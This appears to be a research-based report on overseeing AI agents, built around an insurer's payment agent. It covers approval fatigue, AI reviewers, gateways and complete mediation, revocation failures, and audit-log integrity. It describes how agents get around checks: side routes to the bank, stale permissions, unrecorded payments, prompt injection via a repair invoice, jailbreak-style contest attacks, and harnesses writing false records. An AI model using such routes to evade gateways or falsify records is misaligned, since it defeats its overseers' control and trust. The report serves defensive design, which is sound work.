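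A long run of approvals can also mislead an insurer deciding what to automate next. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts when tired or short of time. A thousand approvals of one type of claim may therefore mean that adjusters have stopped reading, rather than that the claims are safe to pay without review.

### Fewer and better-chosen escalations

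One response is to ask for human approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules forbid some actions and allow others, and a person reviews only the rest. The sorting depends on whether an action is reversible and how much damage it could do. In a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB suggests that banks reserve human judgement for cases such as suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new counterparty. This would also save much of the money and time spent on review.

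Hospital evidence gives this reply some support. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them insignificant. A redesign cut the number by three-quarters, and clinicians accepted more of those that remained. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about certain painkillers, based on a patient's genetic ability to process them. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings, and the rate was 60 per cent in both 2020 and 2024, with no sign of growing fatigue. Neither example shows that harm to patients fell.

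Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions, however. In another arm of the experiment, Yan let people write standing rules for four categories of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11. These participants blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so assignment was not fully random.

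Choosing which alerts to drop is also hard, because doctors disagree about which are safe to remove, as *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* notes. A machine-learning system could predict with 91 to 96 per cent accuracy which alerts doctors would override, but some of those alerts might still have been important. Similarly, an insurer that trains a filter on its adjusters' past approvals would also train it to repeat their oversights.

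### Seeded cases and second reviewers

A *seeded case* is a fake request with a known right answer that a firm mixes in with real ones. Anthropic's experiment used seeded cases and shows that they can measure a reviewer's catch rate, but there is much less evidence that they keep reviewers alert. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, when a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, but if the pattern holds, an occasional test will improve attention on the next case and have little effect after that. An insurer would also have to make sure the gateway could never pay a seeded claim.

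A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two reviewers miss different bad requests. Suppose each catches 60 per cent of bad requests and either can refuse. If their misses are independent, together they catch 84 per cent, because both miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent. If they always miss the same requests, the second adds nothing. A reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved a request may rely on the colleague as people rely on a machine. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

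Hospitals use pharmacists as second reviewers. In the teaching hospital with 38,409 severe alerts, pharmacists made a recommendation in 3.2 per cent of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79 per cent of these recommendations. Pharmacist review therefore changed about one reviewed override in 40. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes another hospital, where doctors had to call a pharmacist for a password before they could override a warning. They still overrode 65 per cent of warnings, but only after a pharmacist had explained the danger. The first study shows that pharmacist review changed some decisions, but neither shows how much harm it prevented.

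### Measuring the review itself

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs its own validation, including when it happens and how it can fail. An insurer could use several measures, but any one of them can mislead on its own.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad requests refused | Seeded cases | Someone who refuses everything gets a perfect score |
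| Good requests approved | Expert recheck of a sample | Someone who approves everything gets a perfect score |
| Reviews that change the action | Comparison of the proposal with the final action | A low figure can mean a good agent or an inattentive reviewer |
| Time per decision | Log of the approval screen | A long time can mean careful reading or an interruption |
| Reviewer's confidence | A question after each decision | Confidence can stay high when the reviewer is wrong |

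The first two measures belong together, which is why Hossain and colleagues reported both. Racioppi plans to measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the request. These measurements are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence of whether the decisions were right.

Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, one needed 39.2 per cent human review and the other 29.6 per cent. One possible reason is that some systems better indicate which of their answers are doubtful.

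### AI reviewers

A second model can review every request without fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. It did worse against attacks designed to defeat it. It missed 12 per cent of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and still missed 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

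The same experiment shows that a tired person may add little to such a reviewer. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the model let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 instead of the model's 937. If the testers' misses had been independent of the model's, they would have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the model missed were also harder for people to recognise.

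Two models are likely to share more errors than a model and a person, especially if one company trained both or they read the same false document. Liu describes a comparable failure in ordinary software. A research package passed every automated check even though its report gave a score of 100 and the package contained a failed certificate with a score of 60. The program that generated the package and the program that checked it shared code and assumptions. Liu recommends that the checker work out important decisions independently. A second model reading the same genuine-looking invoice would add little to the review of the fraudulent claim, but calling the repair firm's other customers might expose the scheme.

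An AI reviewer can also select which actions a person should review. In Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight of the 11 necessary actions to run without an approval prompt and escalated all seven that overreached. The people who received those seven approved them 46 per cent of the time.

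## Gateways: making the check unavoidable

An adjuster's refusal stops a payout only if the payment cannot go ahead without her approval. Suppose an insurer's software checks a $7,200 payout with a policy service, which returns "deny". If the agent has its own working login for the payment system, it can still send the money, and the denial is only logged. To prevent this, the insurer gives the login to a gateway instead of the agent, and the gateway pays only when it has a valid grant.

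*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources. It treats prompts and training only as a first filter and leaves the binding decision to software outside the model.

### The payout at the gateway

The $4,800 payout passes through the gateway in six steps.

1. The agent submits the action and its grant. It holds no credential that the payment service would accept.
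2. The gateway verifies the grant and confirms that it covers this exact payment and is still valid.
3. The gateway marks the grant as used.
4. It adds the credential and calls the payment service, with an identifier that stays the same if it has to retry.
5. It writes the payment service's response to the evidence record.
6. It returns the result to the agent, without the credential.

The gateway has to build the payment instruction from the copy of the action it checked, and the agent must not be able to edit that copy. Otherwise, the agent could change the payment after the check. If the response in step 5 never arrives, the gateway should record the outcome as unknown and query the payment service for that identifier before anyone issues a new grant.

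One program reads the claim file and the payout rules and decides whether to pay. The gateway holds the payment credential and enforces the decision. This separation lets the insurer change its rules without changing the software that can move money, but the gateway must verify, usually through a digital signature, that each approval came from the deciding program.

Several components can also enforce one decision. In Tallam (2026), *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, one component makes the decision, and controls on the network, identities, devices and data enforce it. An action goes ahead only if every applicable control confirms. For the payout, the network might let only the gateway reach the payment service. Tallam built and tested only the core of the deciding component, so how well the four kinds of control would work together is still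 unknown.

### What complete mediation requires

Complete mediation has to cover every route to an effect, and an agent may have more routes than its list of tools shows. If it can run scripts, one of them might contact the payment service directly. It might control a browser where a clerk is logged in to the bank, or be able to add a line to the file that an old system sends the bank each night.

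Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, give a definition that engineers can test. They call the set of routes to an action *closed* under this condition:

`Closed(a) ⇔ for every available path π: if π has the same effect as a, then Governed(π, a) or Denied(π)`

Here *a* is the action, and π is any path by which the agent could bring about an equivalent effect. Each such path must either go through the authorisation procedure for *a* or be blocked. For claim payments, that translates into roughly five conditions:

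- Only the gateway holds a credential that the payment service accepts from software.
- Every other tool that could move the same money goes through the gateway or is out of the agent's reach.
- The agent cannot change the gateway's code, its rules or its list of used grants.
- Nothing can alter the payment between the check and the call to the bank.
- The insurer's list of paths is complete, and someone updates it whenever the agent gets a new tool.

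The last condition is hard to maintain. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

Li and colleagues tested their own system, SpecHarness, which turns written task requirements into checks on an agent. They ran 1,628 tests on its candidate gates and found 11 bypasses. All 11 came from the 748 tests that tried alternative and fallback routes, unusual file paths, and programs started by other programs. The other 880 tests used direct access, malformed requests, or permissions that were out of date or had the wrong scope. An insurer that tested only its payment tool could find no bypasses and still have an open route around its gate.

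The researchers excluded the affected routes from their guarantee. Only 110 of 250 mandatory requirements (44 per cent) qualified for blocking in advance. For the other 140, SpecHarness let the agent work in an isolated space and checked the result before accepting it. This is sensible for a draft report, but a bank transfer usually can't be tested in isolation first. The 44 per cent comes from benchmark tasks that mostly involve producing files, so it is weak evidence of how much of an insurer's work could qualify.

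### Where the check sits

Surapani and colleagues describe six places for a check, from right beside the model to inside the service that carries out the action. A check near the model can detect that a payment is out of place when the user asked only for a summary of some invoices. However, it misses any call that takes another path. A check inside the payment service covers every payment, but often the only context it has is whose credential came with the request. The review recommends several layers of checks, with the service confirming the final operation.

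The agent's software often limits where a firm can attach a control. Wang (2026) notes in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* that publishing data outside a firm might be a typed command in one agent product, a tool call in another and a step in a hosted session in a third. Wang proposes giving all three the same kind of certificate, which states how the control was connected.

| Adapter mode | How the control connects | Wang's rating of its ability to intervene |
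| --- | --- | --- |
| Inline SDK | Its code runs inside the agent's software | Strong |
| Lifecycle hook | The agent's software calls it before and after each tool use | Strong |
| Session adapter | A local program forwards session and tool events to it | Moderate |
| Gateway | It sits at the boundary of an API or protocol | Moderate |
| Bridge | A hosted platform forwards events but keeps control of part of the execution | Selective |
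| Observer | It receives results after execution | Weak |

Wang rates a gateway below inline code, which runs inside the agent's software, while Surapani and colleagues consider the boundary stronger the closer it is to the service. The two rankings measure different things. Inline code can take part in every stage of an action, from the proposal to the final record, but it works only while the surrounding software keeps calling it. Wang's definition of a gateway doesn't require it to hold the only credential. A gateway that does is much harder to bypass, even though it receives less information about the agent's task.

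*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) specifies the Open Agent Passport, a signed list of what an agent may do, which a fixed program checks before each tool call. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the system. Uchibeke states that no tool call can run without permission, but only if the agent's software runs the program first, which the program cannot prove will happen.

### When "approved" means little

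Wang's certificate also states whether an approval could have stopped the action. It uses four classes:

- **Pre-execution gate:** the control can pause the action before it has any effect.
- **Delegated runtime control:** another system close to the tool enforced the decision, and the certificate preserves the record.
- **Runtime controlled:** the agent's own software completed the action, with no firm stop for review beforehand.
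- **Observe only:** the control received its evidence after the action had run, or after the agent had abandoned it.

Suppose the bank sends the $4,800 at 2:00 and the adjuster clicks "approve" at 2:05. Her approval may be genuine, with the right amount and payee, but clicking "refuse" would not have stopped the payment. In the observe-only class, "approved" means that someone looked at the payment afterwards and did not object. If the record did not state its class, an auditor could easily mistake it for one from a gate that held the money until the adjuster decided.

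Wang, who works at Ond Holdings, tested the scheme on 96 scripted cases across four kinds of agent software. The full version sent every case to the expected outcome, such as approval, review or refusal. Without the information on enforceability, accuracy fell to 91.7 per cent, and the share of cases sent for review rose from 29.2 to 37.5 per cent. The cases and decision thresholds are private, so outsiders cannot check whether the benchmark favours the scheme.

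On average, only 51.6 per cent of the expected receipts from the agent software arrived, because the test deliberately included products that allow little more than observation. A firm that connects one control system to all its agents may therefore get the same certificate from each, even though the system can control some agents much less than others.

### APort Vault

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compares payment agents with and without a gate that implements the Open Agent Passport. Uchibeke has a direct commercial interest and designed, ran and analysed the benchmark, but others can recompute the main counts from the released data.

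In a public contest with prize money, people made 4,371 attempts to misuse a payment agent at a simulated bank. Uchibeke replayed these attempts against 14 models from eight companies and completed 225,964 evaluations. An *unpermitted transfer* is a completed payment that the policy did not allow.

| Level | What the policy allowed | Unpermitted transfers, model alone | Unpermitted transfers, with the gate |
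| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Payments to any recipient | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 2 and 3 | Limited payments to approved recipients | 115 of 41,870 (0.27%) | 0 |
| 4 | Limited payments to one approved recipient, with an audit code | 25 of 34,972 (0.07%) | 0 |
| 2 to 4 together | | 140 of 76,842 (0.18%) | 0 of 69,297 |
| 5 | No payments | 5,362 of 22,320 (24.0%) | 0 of 20,109 |

Each level combined its own policy and instructions with a different set of attempts, so the levels don't form a scale of difficulty. At level 5, the instructions told the model to call the payment tool and said that a guard would intercept the call. The 24 per cent therefore mostly reflects models following instructions. Levels 2 to 4 give the meaningful comparison.

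The gate reached zero while still letting payments through. At those three levels, 25,370 evaluations with the gate included a completed payment, every one to an approved recipient. The gate refused 187 of 25,640 transfer calls, 148 of them because of the recipient. Models requested payments about equally often with and without the gate, so the difference came from the gate, not the models' behaviour.

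The 140 failures without the gate came from only 24 of 790 contest sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Because the failures are not fully independent, Uchibeke calculates the uncertainty by session. This puts the upper bound with the gate at 0.38 per cent of sessions, compared with an observed 3 per cent (24 of 790) without it.

Five of the 14 models made no unpermitted transfers at these levels even without the gate. A firm using one of them would have gained nothing measurable from the gate in this test, though other attempts might still succeed. All the requests were hostile, so the benchmark can't show how often the gate would block an honest customer.

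A fixed rule that compares a recipient with a list should score zero, and in the benchmark this implementation did so under sustained pressure. But the simulated bank had only one transfer tool, with the gate directly in front of it, so complete mediation was part of the set-up. An insurer with a nightly payment file and a shared browser login would first have to ensure that every payment passed through the gate.

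### Withdrawing access from several gateways

A large insurer may run several gateways, each with a saved copy of the agent's permissions so that it does not have to check with a central service before every payment. If the insurer withdraws the agent's right to approve storm claims, the change has to reach every copy. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides this process into six stages.

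| Stage | What has happened |
| --- | --- |
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the withdrawal |
| C1 | The sending system has queued a message about it |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiving system has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway on the list has started refusing and has sent a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set observation period |

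An administrator's screen might show "access withdrawn" at any of the first four stages while a gateway is still working from its old copy. Liu and colleagues reproduced this with eight gateways and two receiving systems, each responsible for four gateways. They withdrew an agent's access, and both receivers acknowledged and stored the message. A network fault they had deliberately introduced kept one receiver from passing the message on to its gateways.

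The researchers then sent 225 actions through the eight gateways. Each action would create a file or a database row. The four informed gateways refused all 113 actions sent to them, while the other four let through all 112 of theirs, and every one took effect. No action took effect when the network worked normally, or after the researchers repaired the fault. All 30 rounds gave the same result, as did another 30 on a second set of machines.

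The 112 actions are 49.78 per cent of the total, but this share doesn't measure how often withdrawals fail in practice, because the researchers fixed it in advance by assigning 112 actions to the gateways they cut off. The study showed that four gateways could still obey the old permission despite two successful acknowledgements.

Analysing the acknowledgements more carefully wouldn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues consider two runs whose records are identical up to C3. Every gateway refuses in the first run, but in the second, one gateway never receives the withdrawal and lets an action through. A rule based only on those records must give the same verdict on both runs, so it can't reliably tell success from failure. The evidence has to come from the gateways and from the files, databases or accounts they protect.

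The researchers also tested a live agent on ten tasks, twice in each condition, and withdrew its access after its first tool call. When the gateway enforced the withdrawal, the agent made 31 more calls and the gateway refused them all. When the withdrawal message reached the receiver but went no further, the agent made 344 more calls, which caused 145 changes to files or databases. The agent rarely completed the benchmark tasks in any condition, so these counts show what it attempted and changed, not how much useful work it did.

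When a permission is withdrawn, an insurer could hold all payments until every gateway has confirmed the withdrawal, or it could make each gateway check with the central service before every payment. Both reduce the risk of paying on an old permission, but one broken connection can stop legitimate claims from being paid. Single-use grants that expire quickly limit the risk, because once the issuer stops issuing them, a gateway that has lost contact can pay only on those already in circulation, and only until they expire. Even if every gateway on the insurer's list confirms the withdrawal, a gateway missing from the list may still accept the old permission.

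### Permitted actions that do harm

Even a perfect gateway would allow payment of the fraudulent kitchen claim, and APort Vault has the same problem on a larger scale. In those 25,370 evaluations with completed payments, people were trying to misuse the agent, yet the money went to recipients the policy allowed. Nobody judged whether any of the payments had a legitimate purpose, and Uchibeke cautions against treating a permitted payment as proof of a legitimate purpose.

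Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each acceptable. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. A firm may allow both, but not when the email includes the file's contents. The first version of the Open Agent Passport evaluates every call separately, so someone could split a large transfer into several small ones, each under the limit. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

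Tallam's design keeps a history of the agent's session so that, after the agent has read confidential material, the deciding component can forbid messages to outsiders that it would otherwise allow. The history has to cover everything relevant, which gets harder when the work spreads over several agents or several days. The gateways also have to share it. If eight gateways each enforce a daily limit of $50,000 without sharing their totals, together they can pay out $400,000.

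Even a shared total catches only combinations that somebody anticipated. A rule that adds up payments per incident would catch the two payouts of $4,800 for one burst pipe, provided the claims system links them to the same incident.

### A compromised or unavailable gateway

Only the gateway still holds the credential, so it is a valuable target. An intruder who controls it can pay anyone, with no grant, and write a normal-looking record of the payment. Uchibeke says the Open Agent Passport does not defend against compromised agent software, and Li and colleagues exclude compromised trusted components from their guarantee.

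If an intruder takes over the gateway, the insurer can still limit the damage with controls that the gateway cannot access. The bank can cap daily payments or delay the first payment to a new account. If the deciding program keeps its signing key on another machine, the intruder cannot forge release artifacts, and reconciliation with the bank's ledger will later expose payments made without them.

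When a gateway that fails closed goes down, it blocks authorised payments as well as unauthorised ones. The Open Agent Passport denies a call when it cannot find a valid policy or reach the authorisation service. Operators may configure it to allow calls instead during development or migration, and the log records the override. If a firm forgets to switch this setting back, the gateway will let calls through unchecked whenever it fails.

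Requiring more confirmations makes outages more frequent. Suppose a payment needs confirmation from four components, each of which works 99.9 per cent of the time and fails independently. All four are then available about 99.6 per cent of the time, so payments stop for roughly 35 hours a year, compared with about nine hours for a single component.

Staff will want another way to pay urgent claims during those hours. The insurer can let two clerks make these payments together through the bank's website, with a record of each one. Their login then becomes a second route to the money, so the agent must not be able to use it, whether through a saved password or a browser left open.

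## Retained evidence: what a record can and cannot prove

An intruder in the gateway can falsify its records, so the trust a record deserves depends on who wrote it, who could have changed it since, and what it leaves out.

### From a log line to an evidence record

Engineers keep operational logs to diagnose faults, such as slow payments. An evidence record has to let an outside auditor reconstruct one decision a year later, when the people who ran the system may have forgotten it or left.

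*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) lists seven things to keep for any action that changes something outside the agent, together called the *Minimum Action-Evidence Bundle*. The insurer could fill it in as follows.

| Element of the bundle | For the $4,800 payout |
| --- | --- |
| Delegated identity and scope of authority | The claims agent's own account, acting under the instruction to settle storm claims |
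| Policy identifier and decision | Payout rules, version 12; the $5,000 limit; "allow" |
| State before the action | A hash of the claim file as the gateway read it, with the $4,800 estimate |
| Proposed action with all parameters | The tool, claim number, payee, account number and amount |
| Outcome of the check, and any exception | The identifier of the grant; no human approval required; no override |
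| Handle for the external effect | The bank's payment reference |
| Link to the full trace | An identifier shared by all the agent's tool calls on this claim, with a signed pointer to the log |

Much of this is already in the release artifact, but the payment reference does not exist until the bank responds. That reference links the insurer's decision to one line on the bank statement.

Koch and Wellbrock derived the bundle from 24 published sources and illustrated it with a hypothetical purchasing agent, so nobody has yet shown that it is sufficient in practice. In one of their examples, the agent waits for approval as required but stores only the approval token, without the approver's identity or the state of the budget at the time. As a result, nobody can demonstrate that the purchase was proper, even if it was.

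Standards for such records are unsettled. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a September 2026 IETF draft with seven minimum audit fields. The fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, so an insurer could meet the minimum with a record that shows a payment but not who received it.

When a record is written also affects what it can prove. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that calls for writing each record when the event occurs, rather than reconstructing it after the task is finished. If the insurer assembled its record from the claim file a week later, the file might contain the revised estimate of $7,200, and a payment that was valid when made would look like a breach.

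### Integrity, completeness, authenticity and truth

Vendors sometimes call a log "tamper-proof" or "verifiable" without saying which property they mean. There are at least four, and a record can have any of them without the others.

| Property | Question | How it could fail for the payout | What supports it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity | Has anyone altered the record since it was written? | Someone changes the stored estimate from $7,200 to $4,800 | A hash chain with a copy of its latest hash held elsewhere |
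| Completeness | Is every relevant event in the record? | A second payment leaves no entry | Comparison with a record that someone else keeps |
| Authenticity | Who wrote the record? | A thief signs an approval with the adjuster's key | A digital signature and a well-guarded key |
| Truth | Is the content right? | The repair invoice is genuine-looking but false | Inspection of the house, or a call to the repair firm |

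The adjuster's software creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody used the secret key on exactly this content, but not that the adjuster was the person who used it.

The record of the fraudulent kitchen claim could have the first three properties. It could be unaltered, complete and signed by the right people and programs, even though the flood was deliberate.

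### A chain of three records

A *hash chain* protects integrity by including the hash of each record in the next one:

`h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)`

Here *r_i* is the content of record *i*, *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value, such as the word "GENESIS" in the prototype from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). The hashes below are invented and shortened.

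| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent proposes to pay $4,800 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | The gateway reads an estimate of $7,200 and, because of a fault, allows the payment | 7c1e | b503 |
| 3 | The bank accepts the payment and returns a reference | b503 | 29fa |

Suppose an employee tries to hide the fault by changing the estimate in record 2 to $4,800. A program that recalculates the chain now gets 61d8 for record 2, but record 3 still contains b503. The check fails there, so the auditor also knows where to look.

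A more careful employee also changes record 2's hash to 61d8, copies it into record 3 and recalculates record 3's hash, which becomes a94c. Every link now fits. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for an evidence log, acknowledges that it cannot on its own defend against someone who controls the storage and recalculates the whole chain.

*Anchoring* solves this problem. Soon after writing record 3, the insurer sends that record's hash, 29fa, to a party it doesn't control, such as a timestamping service or a public log that only accepts additions. An auditor who later gets a94c from the insurer's files can compare it with the anchored 29fa and see that someone changed the records. The anchor reveals nothing about the claim, because nobody can work backwards from the hash to the records. Firms with many records usually anchor one combined hash for each batch.

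However, an insider can rewrite the chain freely until the hash leaves the organization, which Racioppi lists as a limitation of the Mandato design. More frequent anchoring, or a second party that signs each record, shortens this period but adds overhead. The anchor also establishes only that the records existed by a certain time. If the insurer anchors at midnight, it can't use the anchor to show that the adjuster approved the payment before the bank sent it at two in the afternoon.

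In Mandato, people correct honest mistakes by adding a new record instead of editing the old one. If a manager later approves an action that the software refused, the approval becomes a new signed record after the refusal, and both remain visible.

### An intact chain with a missing payment

Now suppose the agent's software also pays a second $4,800 through an old interface that writes no record. Records 1 to 3 are unchanged, the chain still verifies and the last hash still matches the anchor, because the second payment was never in the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a recorder with both chaining and anchoring, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

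Sequence numbers can help reveal deleted records. In *HANSARD* (2026), separate recorders log model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegated tasks. Each recorder numbers the events it records, so deleting number 4 leaves a gap between 3 and 5. But an event that bypasses all of these recorders never gets a number, so its absence leaves no gap.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between integrity and completeness on coding agents. An agent's *harness* is the software that runs it, calls its tools and usually writes its record. They found that none of the 16 harnesses they examined kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness itself. They then gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model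 had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger of the messages between harness and model exposed the false record each time.

Records can also have gaps without any sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and prompts the model for a new one, but saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection occurred in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model. The saved records looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the omissions only because of their outside ledger.

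Careful reading is a poor substitute for checking a record against such a ledger. Dai and colleagues made subtle changes to 115 records and mixed them with the originals. The model that best told the two apart flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37 and 10 per cent. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, a mechanical comparison with the ledger found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so the exact rates may not apply to claims handling.

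Zhao argues formally that a second writer is necessary. In one possible month at the insurer, the agent makes two payments, both with valid grants. In another, it also makes a third payment without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both months, so any rule based only on the log must give the same result for both. Such a rule can never reliably confirm that every payment had a grant.

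Disproving such a claim takes much less evidence. A single payment is enough if a trustworthy record shows that the agent made it and a complete list of grants contains no match. Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted and undecidable. In one constructed example, an agent's signed log passes verification and shows three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. Whether the agent sent the fourth is undecidable, because a person may also have used the account. A careless auditor might have called the fourth email a violation by the agent, or ignored it because the signed log was intact.

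### Stating what a record supports

The conditions behind a piece of evidence are easy to lose when a report reduces them to "verified". Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes writing them down with each claim. A claim names an event, a property, the mechanism that supports it, the assumptions it needs, its limitation and the threat it addresses. For the adjuster's approval of the revised payout, this would give:

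| Part of the claim | For the $7,200 approval |
| --- | --- |
| Event | The senior adjuster's approval of the payment |
| Property | Somebody recorded an approval of this exact payment |
| Mechanism | A signed record, a reference to the record before it and an anchored hash |
| Assumptions | Only the adjuster can use her key, the recorder was working, and her role and the rules in force are on file |
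| Limitation | The record does not establish that she had the authority, understood the claim or decided well |
| Threat | Someone later denies or alters the approval |

If an investigator discovers that three adjusters shared one login, the table shows which conclusion this undermines. The record can no longer identify the person who approved the payment, although it is still unaltered.

Brömme also proposes a simple measure of how complete the records are, *C = M / N*, where *N* is the number of events that should have left a record and *M* is the number of those with a checked record. If the claims system lists 500 payouts for the month and the insurer has checked evidence records for 497, coverage is 99.4 per cent. The list of 500 must come from somewhere other than the evidence records, because otherwise the insurer would divide 497 by 497 and report perfect coverage. Even a genuine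 100 per cent does not rule out payments missing from both the claims system and the evidence records.

These conditions also apply to an AI system that audits the records. Its finding is another claim, and someone who can manipulate its inputs can manipulate that finding. Brömme recommends giving the system separate signing keys, recording the model and prompt it used, and having people periodically check its findings against the underlying records. Brömme's own model is a conceptual draft that has not been implemented or tested. So far, its main use is as a checklist for identifying what a vendor's claim leaves out.

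### Checking a whole run

Some violations appear only when an auditor looks at several steps together. A payment may have a perfectly good record of its own and yet follow a refusal that should have stopped it. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a program that checks an entire run from three inputs. The *contract*, C, sets out who the agent acts for, what it may do and for how long. The *trace*, T, is a signed and chained record of its steps. The *replay context*, R, holds the versions of the model, rules and tools, together with the outside inputs the agent received. A run is valid only if it passes every check:

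`PoE(C, T, R) = 1 ⇔ WF ∧ I₁ ∧ I₂ ∧ I₃ ∧ I₄ ∧ I₅ₐ`

For the insurer's agent, these mean roughly the following:

- **WF:** the record is well formed, and its times and order are consistent.
- **I₁:** the run begins with a signed authorisation, and nobody had withdrawn the contract by then.
- **I₂:** each payment refers to an earlier gateway decision that allowed it.
- **I₃:** no payment follows a refusal on the same branch of the run.
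- **I₄:** the signatures and the hash chain verify.
- **I₅ₐ:** the stored inputs, such as the claim file, match the hashes in the trace.

Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on how often a run could pass these checks and still have broken the rules. If the gateway and recorder are uncompromised, the probability is at most a negligible term for forged signatures and hash collisions, plus three others:

`ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock`

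A record can be wrong or incomplete because an effect was never recorded, an input was never declared, or the clock was faulty. Cryptography can't reduce any of these three risks. An insurer can reduce the first by giving payment credentials to a single component, which must get a sealed receipt from the recorder before each payment. A leaked password increases that risk again.

In the prototype, the checks and records added about 2.7 milliseconds to a run. A single tool call went from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds (66 per cent more), and a batch of 50 parallel calls went from 61.2 to 63.9 milliseconds (4.4 per cent more). Either increase would be negligible compared with the time a model takes to write a reply. A typical trace of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes after compression, excluding the stored inputs, which could need ten to a hundred times as much space.

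The researchers also injected writes that skipped the gateway and traces with replaced, reordered or deleted events, in 10,000 trials of each kind. The program rejected all of them and accepted every unmodified trace. Rhodes and Kang point out that these results confirm that the program does what its design requires. The writes that skipped the gateway still appeared in the trace, but without a gateway decision. The test didn't measure writes missing from the trace, which belong to the first error term. Rhodes and Kang work for AlphaBitCore, which built the prototype, and they ran it on one computer. A run can also be valid under a badly written contract.

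### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Many agent products store what a model writes about its reasoning. An auditor can use this text as a lead, for example to see which document the model mentioned before it proposed a payment, but the text is weak evidence of why the model acted. A model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, and the explanation is not guaranteed to match the computation that led to the tool call. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, what a model wrote sometimes contradicted even the tool call.

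Asking the model afterwards to explain its decision is no better, because it can't inspect its earlier computation and instead composes a plausible account from the text in its context. If it approved a claim because of a hidden instruction in the repair invoice, its account might mention only the estimate. The insurer should keep the documents the model read, not just its summary of them.

Readers also tend to give an agent's own words too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked three models to cite evidence for their conclusions about a run, and to say which citations rested on something other than the agent's words. The models overstated the share that did by 18 to 55 percentage points. When the researchers asked one model what had happened in the 14 runs with a planted sentence, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time. This suggests that a fluent account in the record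 can mislead a reviewer, though the study didn't test whether genuine explanations are faithful.

*Replay* gives firmer evidence about a different part of the decision. When the permission decision involves no model, as in EBL-Core and Mandato, an auditor can rerun it on the recorded inputs and should get "allow" again. If the answer differs, the inputs, rules or program are not the ones the insurer used.

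Running the model again may not reproduce its original proposal. Models usually choose their words partly at random, the provider may have replaced the version the insurer used, and the web page the model consulted may have changed. Even if the model proposes the same payout, the auditor learns only that it tends to do so on this file, not why it did so the first time. Rhodes and Kang's proof that a replay gives the same result assumes deterministic software and a complete set of recorded inputs, and a model hosted by another company may not be deterministic. It is more practical to store the model's proposal as an input and replay only the fixed rules. This shows why the gateway allowed the payment, but not why the agent proposed it.

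### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, gives three purposes for these logs: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation.

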